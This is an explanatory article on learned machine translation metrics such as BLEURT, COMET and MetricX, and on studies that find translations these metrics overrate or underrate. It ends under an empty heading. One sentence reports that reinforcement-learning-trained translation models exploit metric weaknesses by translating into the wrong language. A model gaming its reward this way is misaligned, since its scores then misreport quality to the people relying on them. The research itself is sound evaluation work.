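# Adversarial Examples Against Learned Text-Quality Metrics Such as BLEURT and COMET

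## How learned translation metrics work and what counts as an adversarial translation

Machine translation systems produce far more text than people can grade, so developers track quality with automatic metrics, programs that take in a translation and return a score. Older metrics count the words a translation shares with a human one. A learned metric is a neural network trained to predict the rating a person would give. BLEURT, from Google, and COMET, from the translation company Unbabel, both appeared in 2020. COMET's successors and Google's MetricX family have since become standard tools.

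Besides grading translations, developers use learned metrics to pick the best of many candidates or to supply the reward for training a translation model. Both uses favour text that scores highly, and some of that text is bad. An adversarial translation is one that the metric scores highly but that is bad by another standard, such as a different metric or a human reader's judgement. In image recognition, an adversarial example is usually an ordinary picture with a small change that makes a network misclassify it. An adversarial translation need not resemble a good translation, and it can arise unintentionally when a system simply selects the candidate with the highest score.

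### The texts and the human ratings

A translation metric takes up to three texts as input: the original sentence (the source), a machine's translation of it (the candidate), and a person's translation (the reference). In a Portuguese example from *COMET*, Unbabel's public code repository for the metric of that name, the source is "Pode ser entregue dentro de 10 a 15 minutos?" and the reference is "Can it be delivered between 10 to 15 minutes?" One candidate reads "Can you send it for 10 to 15 minutes?", which turns a delivery time into a duration. xCOMET-XL, a member of the COMET family that also marks errors, gave this candidate 0.96 out of 1 and marked "you send it for" as a minor error.

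The scores such a network learns to predict depend on how people rated the translations. In direct assessment (DA), a rater gives each translation a number from 0 to 100. Some raters are stricter than others, so researchers often convert the numbers to z-scores by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, collected direct assessments for years, many of them from crowd workers, and these assessments remain the most abundant training data for metrics.

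Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is slower and more expensive. Professional translators mark every error in a segment (usually a sentence) and label its type and severity. The common weights come from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021): 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for minor punctuation, and 25 for a segment too garbled to annotate. Raters mark at most five errors per segment, so totals run from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst), and the final score is the average over the raters. In 2024 WMT introduced a hybrid, error span annotation (ESA), in which raters mark errors and their severity, then give an overall score from 0 to 100.

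The choice of rating scheme can change how translations rank. Freitag and colleagues had professionals re-annotate ten sets of English–German translations from WMT 2020, three of them by human translators. The MQM ratings placed the three human translations highest, while WMT's own standardised ratings had placed one of them last. MQM raters also disagree with each other. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites a pairwise agreement of about 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English, where 1 would be perfect, and adds that this is still significantly better than for direct assessment. A learned metric is therefore trained to predict noisy ratings, and two metrics can differ simply because their training ratings came from different schemes.

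### From counting words to predicting ratings

Lexical metrics need no training on human ratings. BLEU counts the word sequences that the candidate shares with the reference, and chrF does much the same with characters. Anyone can trace the score by recomputing it by hand. However, a good paraphrase scores badly. In an example that Unbabel distributes with one of its models, the candidate "The fire could be stopped" shares only the words "the fire" with the reference "They were able to control the fire."

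Learned metrics handle such cases better and agree more closely with human judgments. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) compared metrics on pairs of translations from WMT 2019 in which people had rated one above the other. Each metric's score was the number of pairs it ordered correctly minus the number it ordered wrongly, divided by the total. For English–German, BLEU scored 0.248, chrF 0.321 and the best COMET model 0.427. This means that BLEU ordered about 62% of the pairs as people had, and COMET about 71%.

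BLEURT is the simpler of the two 2020 designs. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, started from BERT, a language model that had learned to fill in missing words. They feed it the reference and the candidate together as one sequence, so that the network computes its representation of each word in the light of every word in both texts. A special position at the start of the sequence yields a vector v that summarises the pair, and one linear layer turns this vector into a score:

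ŷ = W·v + b

Training adjusts the layer and BERT itself to minimise the squared difference between ŷ and the human rating.

Sellam and colleagues had only 5,360 human ratings to train on for the WMT 2017 test, so they added a training stage before fitting the network to human ratings. They altered 1.8 million Wikipedia segments by machine, which gave about 6.5 million pairs of an original and an altered version. They made some alterations by masking words and letting BERT fill the gaps, and others by translating the segment into another language and back. In about 30% of the pairs, they also dropped words at random. The network learned to predict automatically computed signals for these pairs, including BLEU, the probability that one text is a back-translation of the other, and a classifier's judgement of whether one text entails the other. The 2020 model covered English only; a later release,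 BLEURT-20, handles other languages.

COMET keeps the texts apart for longer. A multilingual language model, XLM-RoBERTa, processes the source, the candidate and the reference one at a time, and averaging over the words gives one vector for each text: s for the source, h for the candidate (the "hypothesis") and r for the reference. COMET then builds a longer vector out of these:

x = [h; r; h ⊙ s; h ⊙ r; |h − s|; |h − r|]

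The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors, and the bars denote their entry-by-entry absolute difference. Both operations show where the candidate differs from the source and from the reference. A small feed-forward network turns x into a score, and training again minimises the squared error against human judgements. Rei and colleagues left the raw source vector out of x because including it had added almost nothing in early trials. They trained one such model on MQM scores and another on how much editing a translator needed to do to fix the candidate. They also built a separate model that learns from rankings.

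*The Inside Story* (2023) points out this difference between encoding texts separately and encoding them jointly. The difference matters for errors of detail because COMET encodes each sentence as a single vector before comparing them, and the network that computes the score cannot use any information about the candidate that its vector leaves out.

Later metrics vary the inputs, the output or the underlying language model:

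- UniTE, by Wan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *UniTE*, joins the candidate with the source, the reference or both in one sequence, so that a single model covers all three cases.
- CometKiwi, by Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *CometKiwi*, is a quality estimation (QE) metric: it processes source and candidate together and needs no reference at scoring time.
- xCOMET, by Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, labels error spans as minor, major or critical, converts them into an MQM-style score and mixes this with its direct predictions of quality.
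- MetricX-24, by Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *MetricX-24*, uses a model of 13 billion parameters, works with or without a reference, and included artificially damaged translations in its training data.
- MetricX-25, by Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, switches to Google's Gemma 3 model and predicts either MQM or ESA scores, depending on a label in the input.

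The scales do not match, and the two MetricX scales run the other way:

| Metric | Input besides the candidate | Scale | Better is |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-20 | reference | mostly 0 to 1 | higher |
| COMET (2022 default model) | source and reference | 0 to 1 | higher |
| UniTE | source, reference or both | mostly 0 to 1 | higher |
| CometKiwi | source | 0 to 1 | higher |
| xCOMET | source, reference or both | 0 to 1 | higher |
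| MetricX-24 | source, reference or both | 0 to 25 | lower |
| MetricX-25 (MQM mode) | source, with or without reference | from 0, no upper limit | lower |

"COMET" is the name of a family of models that differ considerably. Unbabel's *COMET Metrics* lists more than a dozen. Those from before 2022 predict z-scores, which have no fixed range. *COMET-22* describes an entry to the WMT 2022 competition that combined two models, but the public default is a single model. Scores also depend on the software version. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the same 2022 model on the same English–Chinese translations and got 0.911 with an outdated version of the package and 0.862 with the current one. At least 12% of the 417 papers they examined reported COMET scores without saying which model had produced them.

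### Why agreement with people on ordinary output does not carry over

Researchers validate learned metrics by checking how well their scores correlate with human ratings of output from real translation systems, most of which is fluent and on topic. The training data are similar, so training moves the network's score towards the human rating for this kind of text but doesn't specify what the score should be for any other kind.

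Sellam and colleagues anticipated the problem in 2020. They trained BLEURT on mostly low-rated translations and tested it on mostly high-rated ones, widening the gap step by step. Without the training stage on artificial Wikipedia pairs, BLEURT's agreement with human ratings fell below that of sentence-level BLEU well before the widest gap. With that stage, BLEURT held up until the most extreme setting, which left only 11.9% of the training records. So the artificial pairs help, at least with shifts in quality. But the experiment used real system output, and the artificial pairs only cover the kinds of damage that someone thought of in advance.

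In 2024, Zouhar and colleagues tested the 2022 default COMET model on inputs further from its training data. One system's English–Russian translations scored 0.853 on average. When they replaced these with the same system's Ukrainian translations, the average fell only to 0.797, although every sentence was now in the wrong language. Fluent Russian sentences unrelated to the source scored 0.463, and empty lines scored 0.316. An empty line should score 0 under the rules of direct assessment, but the training data probably contained none.

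In another experiment, they trained a COMET model with the year of the data written in front of each translation. Human ratings had been higher in 2021 than in 2019. At test time, changing the tag from 2019 to 2021 raised the average score from 0.737 to 0.749, even though the translations were the same. The tag is artificial and the effect is small, but the model's scores clearly depended on something other than translation quality. Subtler marks of domain or style could have the same effect.

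The bad texts in these tests still scored below the good ones on average, which may be enough for comparing ordinary systems. On the WMT 2023 English–German data, the 2022 model put 88.5% of pairs of systems in the same order as human raters did, but its rank correlation with human raters on individual segments was only 0.274. *COMET-poly* (Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) reports even lower correlations on WMT 2024 segments for a standard COMET model trained as a baseline for the study: 0.245 with a reference and 0.105 without one. Errors on single segments largely cancel out in an average over a test set. They do not cancel when a program searches many texts for the same source and keeps the one with the highest score, because it will tend to keep unusual texts that the metric overrates. A correlation is a poor guide to this problem because it describes how the metric performs on typical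 texts.

### Choosing among candidates: MBR decoding and QE reranking

The usual baseline is greedy decoding, in which the translation model outputs the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) at every step, without using a metric. The two common ways to use a metric during decoding both start with the model generating a set of candidate translations, often by random sampling.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding chooses the candidate that a metric rates as most similar, on average, to the others. No human reference exists at this point, so each candidate serves in turn as a stand-in reference. For a source x and a set C of n candidates, with u(x, y, y′) for the metric's score of candidate y against y′ as the reference, the choice is

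ŷ = argmax over y in C of [1/(n − 1)] · Σ u(x, y, y′), where the sum runs over every y′ in C except y.

The reasoning is that the candidates are samples of what the model considers plausible, so a translation close to most of them is unlikely to be badly wrong. A metric such as BLEURT, which has no use for the source, simply drops x. Take the Portuguese question again, with three candidates and invented scores:

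| Candidate | against A | against B | against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Can it be delivered within 10 to 15 minutes? | – | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.825 |
| B: Can it be delivered in 10 to 15 minutes? | 0.94 | – | 0.72 | 0.830 |
| C: Can you send it for 10 to 15 minutes? | 0.66 | 0.68 | – | 0.670 |

B wins narrowly, and the mistranslation C loses because it scores low against both A and B. Now suppose the metric misses this particular error and scores C at 0.90 against both A and B. C's average rises to 0.90 and C wins, although none of the translations has changed.

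The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates, so a thousand candidates need 999,000 comparisons. Unbabel's software therefore lets users first cut the list with a QE metric. Cutting it to the best 100, for example, leaves 9,900 comparisons.

QE reranking does without the comparisons. A QE metric q scores each candidate against the source alone, and the highest score wins:

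ŷ = argmax over y in C of q(x, y)

QE reranking needs only n scores, but it also removes a safeguard. Under MBR decoding, a strange candidate wins only if the metric overrates it against many different stand-in references, whereas under QE reranking a single overestimate is enough. If q gives A and B 0.81 and 0.80 but overrates C at 0.83, the output is C. The metric also has no text in the target language to compare the candidate with, and Zouhar and colleagues point out that CometKiwi cannot determine which language the candidate should be in.

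With either method, the winning translation's score is poor evidence of its quality. The highest of many noisy scores is usually inflated by chance error, and this error tends to grow with the number of candidates. The metric used to choose the translation, here the optimised metric, therefore cannot also be used to evaluate it.

### Three standards for calling a high-scoring translation bad

Researchers have used three kinds of judge in its place.

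The easiest check is a held-out metric, one that had no part in the optimisation. The two metrics disagree if the optimised metric's score rises while the held-out metric's score falls, and some researchers set numerical cut-offs on both scores to decide which individual translations count as adversarial. The result can depend on which metric they hold out. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained an English–German model to raise its COMET score. COMET rose by 13.4% and UniTE, given source and reference, by 9.9%, while BLEU fell by 14.8%. The training therefore made the translations worse as measured by BLEU but better as measured by UniTE. Yan and colleagues suggest that the new translations may have been close to the reference in meaning but different in wording, which BLEU would penalise without good reason. UniTE, on the other hand, may well miss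 errors that COMET misses, because it builds on the same language model and its scores correlate strongly with COMET's. The choice of held-out metric hardly mattered when the same group optimised BLEURT for English–German, because BLEURT rose by 15% and every other metric they tracked fell, most of them to zero or below.

A simpler check is to have someone who knows both languages compare the translation with the source and decide whether it contains a serious error, such as a wrong statement or a missing part. This catches errors that two related metrics share, and it accepts unusual wording that a lexical metric would have marked down. The result depends on what the reader considers serious. xCOMET classified the mistake in the Portuguese example as minor, and its conversion from error spans gives 0.96 for one minor error. A reader who considers it a serious mistranslation of a customer's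 question about delivery would call it major, and the same conversion would then give 0.80.

Full human rating, by MQM or direct assessment, also counts minor errors. Under the weights of Freitag and colleagues, five minor errors total 5 points, the same as one major error, but only the major error fails a check for serious errors. Raters can therefore judge a set of translations worse than the greedy baseline even when a reader checking for serious errors would flag none of them. The average rating can also improve when a method fixes many minor errors but introduces a few serious ones. The main obstacle to full rating is cost. For English–German alone, Freitag and colleagues needed six professionals to annotate about 7,000 segments each.

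These differences are large enough that a rate of adversarial translations can't be interpreted without knowing which judge was used and which texts it examined. A reader who checks only translations on which two metrics disagree will find serious errors more often than one who checks a random sample of the same system's output, and neither rate can be inferred from the other. Agreement among many metrics also can't replace human ratings. At WMT 2024, Unbabel's Tower-70B, which used MBR decoding, led on all the automatic metrics, but Zouhar and colleagues note that its lead was much less clear with human raters.

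## Tests with known errors, and metrics retrained to pass them (2021 to 2026)

The simplest way to find out which errors a metric misses is to damage a good translation in a known way and see whether the score falls. The tester picks the error, so nobody has to rate the result. Such a test can show that a metric doesn't penalize wrong dates, for example, but not how often translation systems get dates wrong, or whether a program that searches for high scores would end up with such errors.

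### Damaging a human translation

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, tested metrics for translation, summarisation and open-ended writing. For translation they took 1,000 German segments from WMT 2021, each with two human English translations, and used one as the candidate and the other as the reference. They computed each metric's average score for the candidates before and after damaging them. A metric failed if its average did not fall.

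They designed 18 general kinds of damage. Ten harm fluency, such as removing articles or cutting off the end of the text, and eight harm the meaning, such as negating sentences or exchanging names. Most of them come in graded amounts, measured as

noise ratio = average of Levenshtein(h′, h) / length(h)

Here h is the intact candidate, h′ is the damaged one, and the Levenshtein distance is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. A metric's score should keep falling as the noise ratio rises.

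Most metrics passed most of these tests. On the WMT sentences, only COMET-QE, an older QE metric from the COMET family, failed any of them. In the test it failed, a language model replaces words one after another with plausible alternatives without access to the source, so the text stays fluent but its meaning changes. "Greens and SPD blamed the State government for shared responsibility" became "Greens and others blamed the federal government for its failure", and COMET-QE's score rose by 18.61%.

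The metrics did worse on longer texts. Several, including COMET-QE and BERTScore, failed when news summaries, paragraphs from TED talks and Wikipedia passages lost their endings. BERTScore, which is not trained on human ratings, matches the words of candidate and reference by comparing their vectors in a language model. As the summaries got shorter, a larger share of their remaining words matched the reference, which cancelled the loss from the missing part. He et al. think the metrics passed this test on WMT because the two human translations were nearly identical, which made missing words easy to detect.

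The group designed other tests around how particular metrics work. UniEval, which scores summaries by putting yes-or-no questions about them to a language model, gave 0.905 to candidates that contained no summary, only the assertion that they were coherent, consistent and relevant. It gave human-written summaries 0.864. For open-ended text, random strings of common four-word phrases did better than real Wikipedia passages on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts a text. In a test of repetition, the group appended copies of a translation's last four tokens. BLEURT's average fell from 0.716 to 0.666 with ten copies but rose to 0.689 with thirty.

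BLEU passed every translation test, although it agrees less well with human ratings than the learned metrics do. Passing therefore does not prove that a metric is good, and He and colleagues add that their list of errors is incomplete. They also searched for errors with a program that deleted or replaced one word of a human translation at a time and kept whichever change left BERTScore highest. One edit changed the number of coworkers in a sentence from seven to eight, and BERTScore rose by 0.28%. When they turned such edits into general rules and applied them to the whole test set, the effect disappeared because each edit worked on only some of the sentences.

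### Accuracy by type of error

*ACES*, published by Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou in December 2022, measured how often metrics go wrong on single sentences, which a pass or fail on an average doesn't show. It has 36,476 examples covering 68 phenomena and 146 language pairs, whereas WMT's challenge set from the year before covered only a few well-resourced languages. Each example consists of a source, a reference, a good translation and a worse one. A metric is right if it scores the good translation higher, and a tie counts as wrong. *ACES* subtracts the number of wrong choices from the number of correct ones and divides the result by the total, the same statistic that Rei and colleagues used for COMET. The table converts the average for each category into the percentage of correct choices. COMET-22 and CometKiwi are the ensembles that competed at WMT 2022.

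| Error in the worse translation | chrF | BLEURT-20 | COMET-22 | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 89 | 91 | 90 | 92 |
| Addition | 82 | 72 | 67 | 68 |
| Mistranslation | 58 | 71 | 78 | 82 |
| Word too specific | 15 | 60 | 85 | 87 |
| Word too general | 20 | 51 | 77 | 79 |
| Real-world knowledge | 35 | 70 | 79 | 79 |
| Untranslated text | 89 | 87 | 77 | 62 |
| Wrong language | 85 | 77 | 34 | 32 |

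The low figures for chrF come from how the pairs are built. To make a word too specific, the program copies the reference and replaces one noun with a narrower term, while the good translation is worded differently from the reference. A metric that counts shared characters therefore nearly always gives the copy the higher score. The 2022 learned metrics do far better on these pairs, but they do worse than chrF on added material and on text in the wrong language.

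The mistranslation category includes errors that invent or alter details such as numbers, names, dates and units. On these errors, the 2020 COMET model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance, and BLEURT-20 was right 57% of the time. COMET-22 reached 73%, and one of the MetricX models submitted that year reached 86%. Experiments that drew samples from a translation model also found that COMET was insensitive to errors in numbers and names.

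The choice of training ratings also affected which errors a metric missed. Two MetricX models of the same size competed in 2022, one trained only on direct assessments and the other on both direct assessments and MQM ratings. The model trained on both was more accurate on altered details (84% versus 75%) but less accurate on additions (36% versus 70%). Amrhein and colleagues found that no metric was best across all categories and recommended combining metrics with different strengths.

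### A near-copy with an error against a correct paraphrase

Chen and Eger (2022), in *MENLI*, made high word overlap the principle of the whole test. They start from a reference r and make two candidates. One is a paraphrase p, which keeps the meaning but changes the wording as much as possible. The other, r′, is the reference itself with one error in it. A metric m is right if

m(r, p) > m(r, r′)

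In one example, the reference puts bilateral trade at more than $100 billion a year. The paraphrase has "one hundred billion dollars", and the wrong candidate copies the reference but changes the figure to $814 billion. Nine of the twelve kinds of error concern content, including additions, omissions, negation and wrong names, numbers and pronouns. The other three are jumbled word order, spelling mistakes and faulty verb agreement. For QE metrics, the comparison uses the source, and the wrong candidate is a Google Translate output with an error added. Chen and Eger expected Google Translate to follow the source more literally than a human translator would.

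Sentence-level BLEU was right in 32.9% of the pairs, BERTScore in 65.3%, COMET in 67.4% and BLEURT in 74.8%, where guessing would give 50%. COMET's figure covers only the two datasets that include source sentences, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. BLEURT and COMET did well on omissions, additions and jumbled words, where the better metrics scored roughly 80 to 100%. On wrong names, numbers and pronouns, most existing metrics scored only about 29 to 70%.

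Karpinska and colleagues had reported accuracies above 95% for the best metrics in the same year. Chen and Eger attribute the gap to the choice of pairs. In the easier test, the two candidates are a translation t and a damaged copy t′ of the same translation, and the metric must satisfy

m(r, t) > m(r, t′)

In the easier test, the two candidates differ only in the error, so any penalty for the error is enough to rank them correctly. In the harder test, the metric must also disregard a large difference in wording that favours the wrong candidate. A metric can look robust in the easier test and still fail the harder one on the same kind of error. A program that chooses among sampled translations must often compare pairs closer to the harder kind, because the samples differ in wording as well as in their errors.

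As a remedy, Chen and Eger turned to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Their metric N is the probability that reference and candidate entail each other, averaged over the two directions. The two versions of N were right in 85.0% and 86.6% of the pairs. On ordinary WMT output, however, their correlation with human ratings of segments was only about 0.45, against 0.68 for COMET and 0.71 for BLEURT. A weighted average did better than either part alone:

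C = w·N + (1 − w)·M

M is the existing metric, and both scores are first rescaled to the range 0 to 1. With w = 0.2, the accuracy of COMET and BLEURT on the difficult pairs rose by about 10 to 20%. COMET's correlation with human ratings improved by 1.5%, while BLEURT's fell slightly.

### Scores that fall too far

Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, looked for scores that drop too low, whereas all the tests above check for scores that stay too high. They took about 19,000 German–English translations by systems from WMT 2012, 2017 and 2022 and rescaled each metric to a standard deviation of 1. Four existing attack programs then searched for small changes that lowered the score by more than one standard deviation. To keep the changed sentences reasonably fluent, they limited the rise in perplexity under GPT-2. The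 table shows the percentage of translations for which each program succeeded, as a range over the three years.

| Attack | What it changes | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | replaces, inserts or merges words | 99 | 99–100 | 20–21 |
| Faster Genetic | substitutes words | 71–76 | 75–80 | 12 |
| Input Reduction | deletes words | 38–44 | 31–34 | 50–53 |
| DeepWordBug | alters characters | 7–11 | 7–12 | 10–18 |

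These percentages alone don't show that the metrics are wrong, since a changed word may well make a translation worse. Huang and Baldwin therefore had fluent English speakers rate 2,800 of the translations before and after the change. When "a large pot" became "a large casserole" in one translation, COMET's score fell by 2.44 standard deviations and the human rating fell by 0.95. Across three metrics, three years of data and four attacks, the metric's scores fell significantly further than the human ratings in 25 of 36 combinations. The changes also reduced BLEURT's and COMET's agreement with human ratings most on the 2022 translations, which were the best to begin with. CLARE and Faster Genetic lowered COMET's correlation with human ratings on that year's data by more than 0.4.

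The search kept only changes that caused a large drop in the score, so the sample overrepresents exaggerated drops. The result is good evidence that such sentences are easy to find, but it doesn't show that metrics mark down the average flawed translation too heavily.

For a program that maximises the score, a score that is too low usually does less harm than one that is too high. If the metric underrates one good candidate, another good one can win and the output hardly suffers, but a single overrated bad candidate can be enough to spoil it. Suppose there are 100 bad candidates and 10 good ones. If each bad candidate has a 1% chance of outscoring every good one, and these chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is

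1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the metric instead underrates each good candidate independently with a probability of 10%, it underrates all ten with a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But real errors are not independent. A metric that underrates every unusual but correct wording can eliminate all the good candidates, and a bad one then wins even if the metric doesn't overrate it. The same asymmetry appears in training, which makes underrated wordings rarer in the model's output and overrated errors more common.

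Most of Huang and Baldwin's examples are therefore more of a problem for evaluation than for selection. Chen and Eger's pairs are more worrying because the metric scores the wrong candidate higher.

### Empty lines, copied sources and the wrong language

Some metrics miss even obvious errors. He and colleagues submitted the German source sentences as the English translations. COMET with a reference dropped from 0.531 to −0.079, but COMET-QE rose from 0.114, its average for the human translations, to 0.126. COMET-QE does not check the language, so a copy of the source counts as a perfect match. In ACES, UniTE without a reference was right on only 19% of the untranslated category, which includes some whole copied sentences.

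Zouhar and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024 on the 2022 COMET and CometKiwi models. Scores fell further with a more distant language than in the Russian–Ukrainian swap described earlier. Replacing Chinese translations with Russian ones lowered the average COMET score from 0.862 to 0.655, while fluent Chinese sentences unrelated to the source scored 0.435. Correct meaning therefore raises a COMET score more than correct language does. Neither text is usable for someone who asked for Chinese, though some people might agree with the ranking.

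ACES shows the same weakness using pairs in which the wrong candidate is a human translation into a related language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish, and the right one is a machine translation into the requested language. COMET-22 scored the right candidate higher in 34% of these pairs. CometKiwi did so in 32%, but its failure is less serious because its input doesn't specify the requested language, and the human translation may well be the better text. Reinforcement learning has since produced translation models that exploit this weakness by translating into the wrong language.

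Empty lines are a smaller problem for selecting among candidate translations, because they rarely outscore a real translation of the same source. In German-to-English translation, CometKiwi gave empty lines 0.537 on average, compared with 0.447 for fluent but unrelated sentences and 0.794 for the real system's translations. Across eight language directions, an empty line beat the real translation in 21 of 12,861 cases under COMET and in 25 under CometKiwi. An empty candidate would therefore win mainly where all the alternatives were very poor.

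Zouhar and colleagues recommend using a program outside the metric to give a score of 0 to empty lines and to any text that language identification finds is in an unexpected language. They also advise checking the results with BLEU or chrF, which give almost no credit to text in another script. These checks take little compute and catch the crudest errors, but they miss a wrong number in a fluent sentence.

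### Training metrics on the known failures

The other response is to train metrics on examples they score wrongly. BLEURT's artificial Wikipedia pairs were an early version of this idea, and Huang and Baldwin suggest training BLEURT and COMET on the damaged sentences their attacks produced.

Google has done this with MetricX. Juraska and colleagues trained MetricX-25 in two stages, first on direct assessments and then on a mixture of direct assessments and MQM scores. Both stages included a small share of synthetic examples made from WMT data, which they had introduced with MetricX-24. These examples represent kinds of bad translation that ordinary training data barely cover because real systems seldom produce them. They include translations with too much or too little content, fluent but unrelated translations, and translations with missing punctuation. Many are labelled with the worst MQM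 score, 25.

MetricX-25 also receives the names of the source and target languages, including the country if a language has several major varieties. Juraska and colleagues added these names to help the metric recognise when untranslated text is appropriate and assess translation between dialects. The target language's name also gives MetricX-25 information that CometKiwi lacks for detecting a candidate in the wrong language.

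The effect of the synthetic examples is harder to isolate. On WMT 2024 data, with both metrics given a reference, the main version of MetricX-25 agreed with human judgments on more pairs of segments than MetricX-24 did. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 55.5% for English–German and from 53.9% to 57.7% for Japanese–Chinese. When ranking whole systems, MetricX-25 did better for Japanese–Chinese but worse for English–German and English–Spanish. The gains can't be credited to the synthetic examples, because MetricX-24 already used them and MetricX-25 also changed the underlying language model and input format. The comparison also uses ordinary system output, which rarely contains the failures the synthetic examples were designed to address.

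Even a clear gain on those failures would not show whether the metric also improves on other errors. A metric trained to give unrelated sentences the worst score may still overrate a related sentence with one wrong detail.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

WMT has continued to invite researchers to build test sets that expose weaknesses in metrics. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) summarises the 2025 sets and concludes that current metrics still have major weaknesses. These include high scores for fluent but irrelevant content, systematic gender bias, unstable scores for poor or unusual output, and low agreement with people for languages with little data. MetricX's synthetic examples target the first of these, among other failures. The conclusion concerns the field as a whole and doesn't imply that every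 metric has every weakness.

In *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection*, Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues (August 2026) had two translation experts write 1,850 faulty Greek translations by adding a single error to human translations of English sentences. Both experts approved every faulty translation. The public 2022 CometKiwi model, an older metric still in use, scored the correct version higher than the faulty one in 94.49% of the pairs.

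| Error | Pairs | CometKiwi correct (%) | Average difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 150 | 100.00 | 0.1103 |
| Omission | 150 | 99.33 | 0.1198 |
| Negation | 150 | 99.33 | 0.1051 |
| Named entity | 150 | 98.67 | 0.1130 |
| Number | 150 | 89.33 | 0.0148 |
| Pronoun and its referent | 75 | 89.33 | 0.0132 |
| Tense and aspect | 150 | 82.67 | 0.0112 |
| Date and time | 75 | 72.00 | 0.0027 |

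Dates and times make up 4% of the pairs but account for 21 of the 102 mistakes. Kalogeros and colleagues also tested five general-purpose models that turn a sentence into a vector, comparing the vectors of source and translation. These models were right on 93 to 100% of the date and time pairs, although the best of them reached only 89.30% overall, so the information is not inherently hard for a neural network to pick up. The 72% is a rough figure because it comes from only 75 pairs in one language pair, but the other models did much better on the same sentences.

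These pairs are also easier because each compares a translation with a damaged copy of itself. A wrong date lowers CometKiwi's score by only 0.0027 on average, compared with 0.1198 for an omission. In QE reranking, the candidate with the wrong date usually differs from the others in more than the date, so a slight advantage in wording is enough for it to win.

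## Bad translations that COMET prefers among a model's own samples (2022)

*Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) looks for errors in a translation model's own output, whereas the tests described so far start with an error the tester chose. Amrhein and Sennrich had the model generate many candidates for each sentence, used MBR decoding to pick the one with the highest average COMET score, and examined the translations picked. If an error is more common in these translations than in those picked from the same candidates using another metric, COMET probably penalises it too lightly. The paper first appeared as a preprint in February 2022, before ACES, which Amrhein also co-wrote.

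### One hundred samples per sentence

Amrhein and Sennrich trained two fairly small translation models, one for each direction between English and German, on about 5.6 million sentence pairs. They took source sentences from the WMT 2021 news test sets, 1,000 in German and 1,002 in English, each with at least two human translations. For each sentence, the model produced 100 samples, drawing each token at random according to its predicted probabilities. The researchers tested two COMET models, one from 2020 that predicts direct assessments and one from 2021 that predicts MQM scores. Neither had been trained on the test sets.

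For comparison, they ran MBR decoding on the samples with BLEU and with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words. They also included the output of beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial translations at each step and uses no metric. The BLEU and chrF++ runs are more informative for judging COMET, because beam search differs from the COMET runs both in its candidates and in how it chooses among them.

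They first compared the translations that scored highest under each metric. One German sentence reports that a musician named Green left his band in 1970, three years after it formed. The top chrF++ translation had the right year, but the top COMET translation was "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980." In another top COMET translation, the Algerian president Tebboune became "Tebboene". These translations scored highest even though most of the 100 samples had the correct number or name.

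To see how common this was, they counted matches automatically. For numbers, a pattern-matching program extracted the figures from the source and from the translation and computed

F1 = 2m / (a + b)

where a is the count of numbers in the source, b the count in the translation, and m the count that match. For names, a language-processing library called spaCy picked out the people mentioned in the translation and in the human reference, and the same formula measured their overlap. The table gives F1 in percent. In its last column, which covers both directions, are the genuine number errors that remained after the researchers had checked every apparent mismatch by hand.

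| Translation | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German | Genuine number errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 93.2 | 93.5 | – | – | – |
| Second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 | – |
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 | – |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 | 4.6 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 | 4.4 |
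| MBR with COMET 2020 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 | 7.2 |
| MBR with COMET 2021 | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 | 16.6 |

The human translations score below 100 because the program counts "15:00" for "3 pm" or "fifteen" for "15" as a mismatch. About 3% of all numbers were false alarms like these, whichever metric selected the translations, so they do not explain the gap between COMET and the lexical metrics. The percentages in the last column are shares of the numbers in the source or the translation, not shares of translations that contain a wrong number.

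The evidence on names is weaker. Even the names in the second human translation matched the reference only about three quarters of the time, and nobody checked the mismatches by hand. The 2020 COMET model did clearly worse on names than BLEU from English into German, but no worse from German into English.

Much of the 2021 model's 16.6% error rate came from comparing candidates with flawed samples, which its developers had not trained it to do. In a further experiment, Amrhein and Sennrich replaced these stand-in references with the two human translations and again picked the highest-scoring sample. The 2021 model's F1 for numbers rose from 82.4 to 91.4 for German into English and from 77.1 to 86.0 for English into German. The 2020 model's figures barely changed, and for English into German both COMET models still did worse than either lexical metric.

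### How much a wrong number costs

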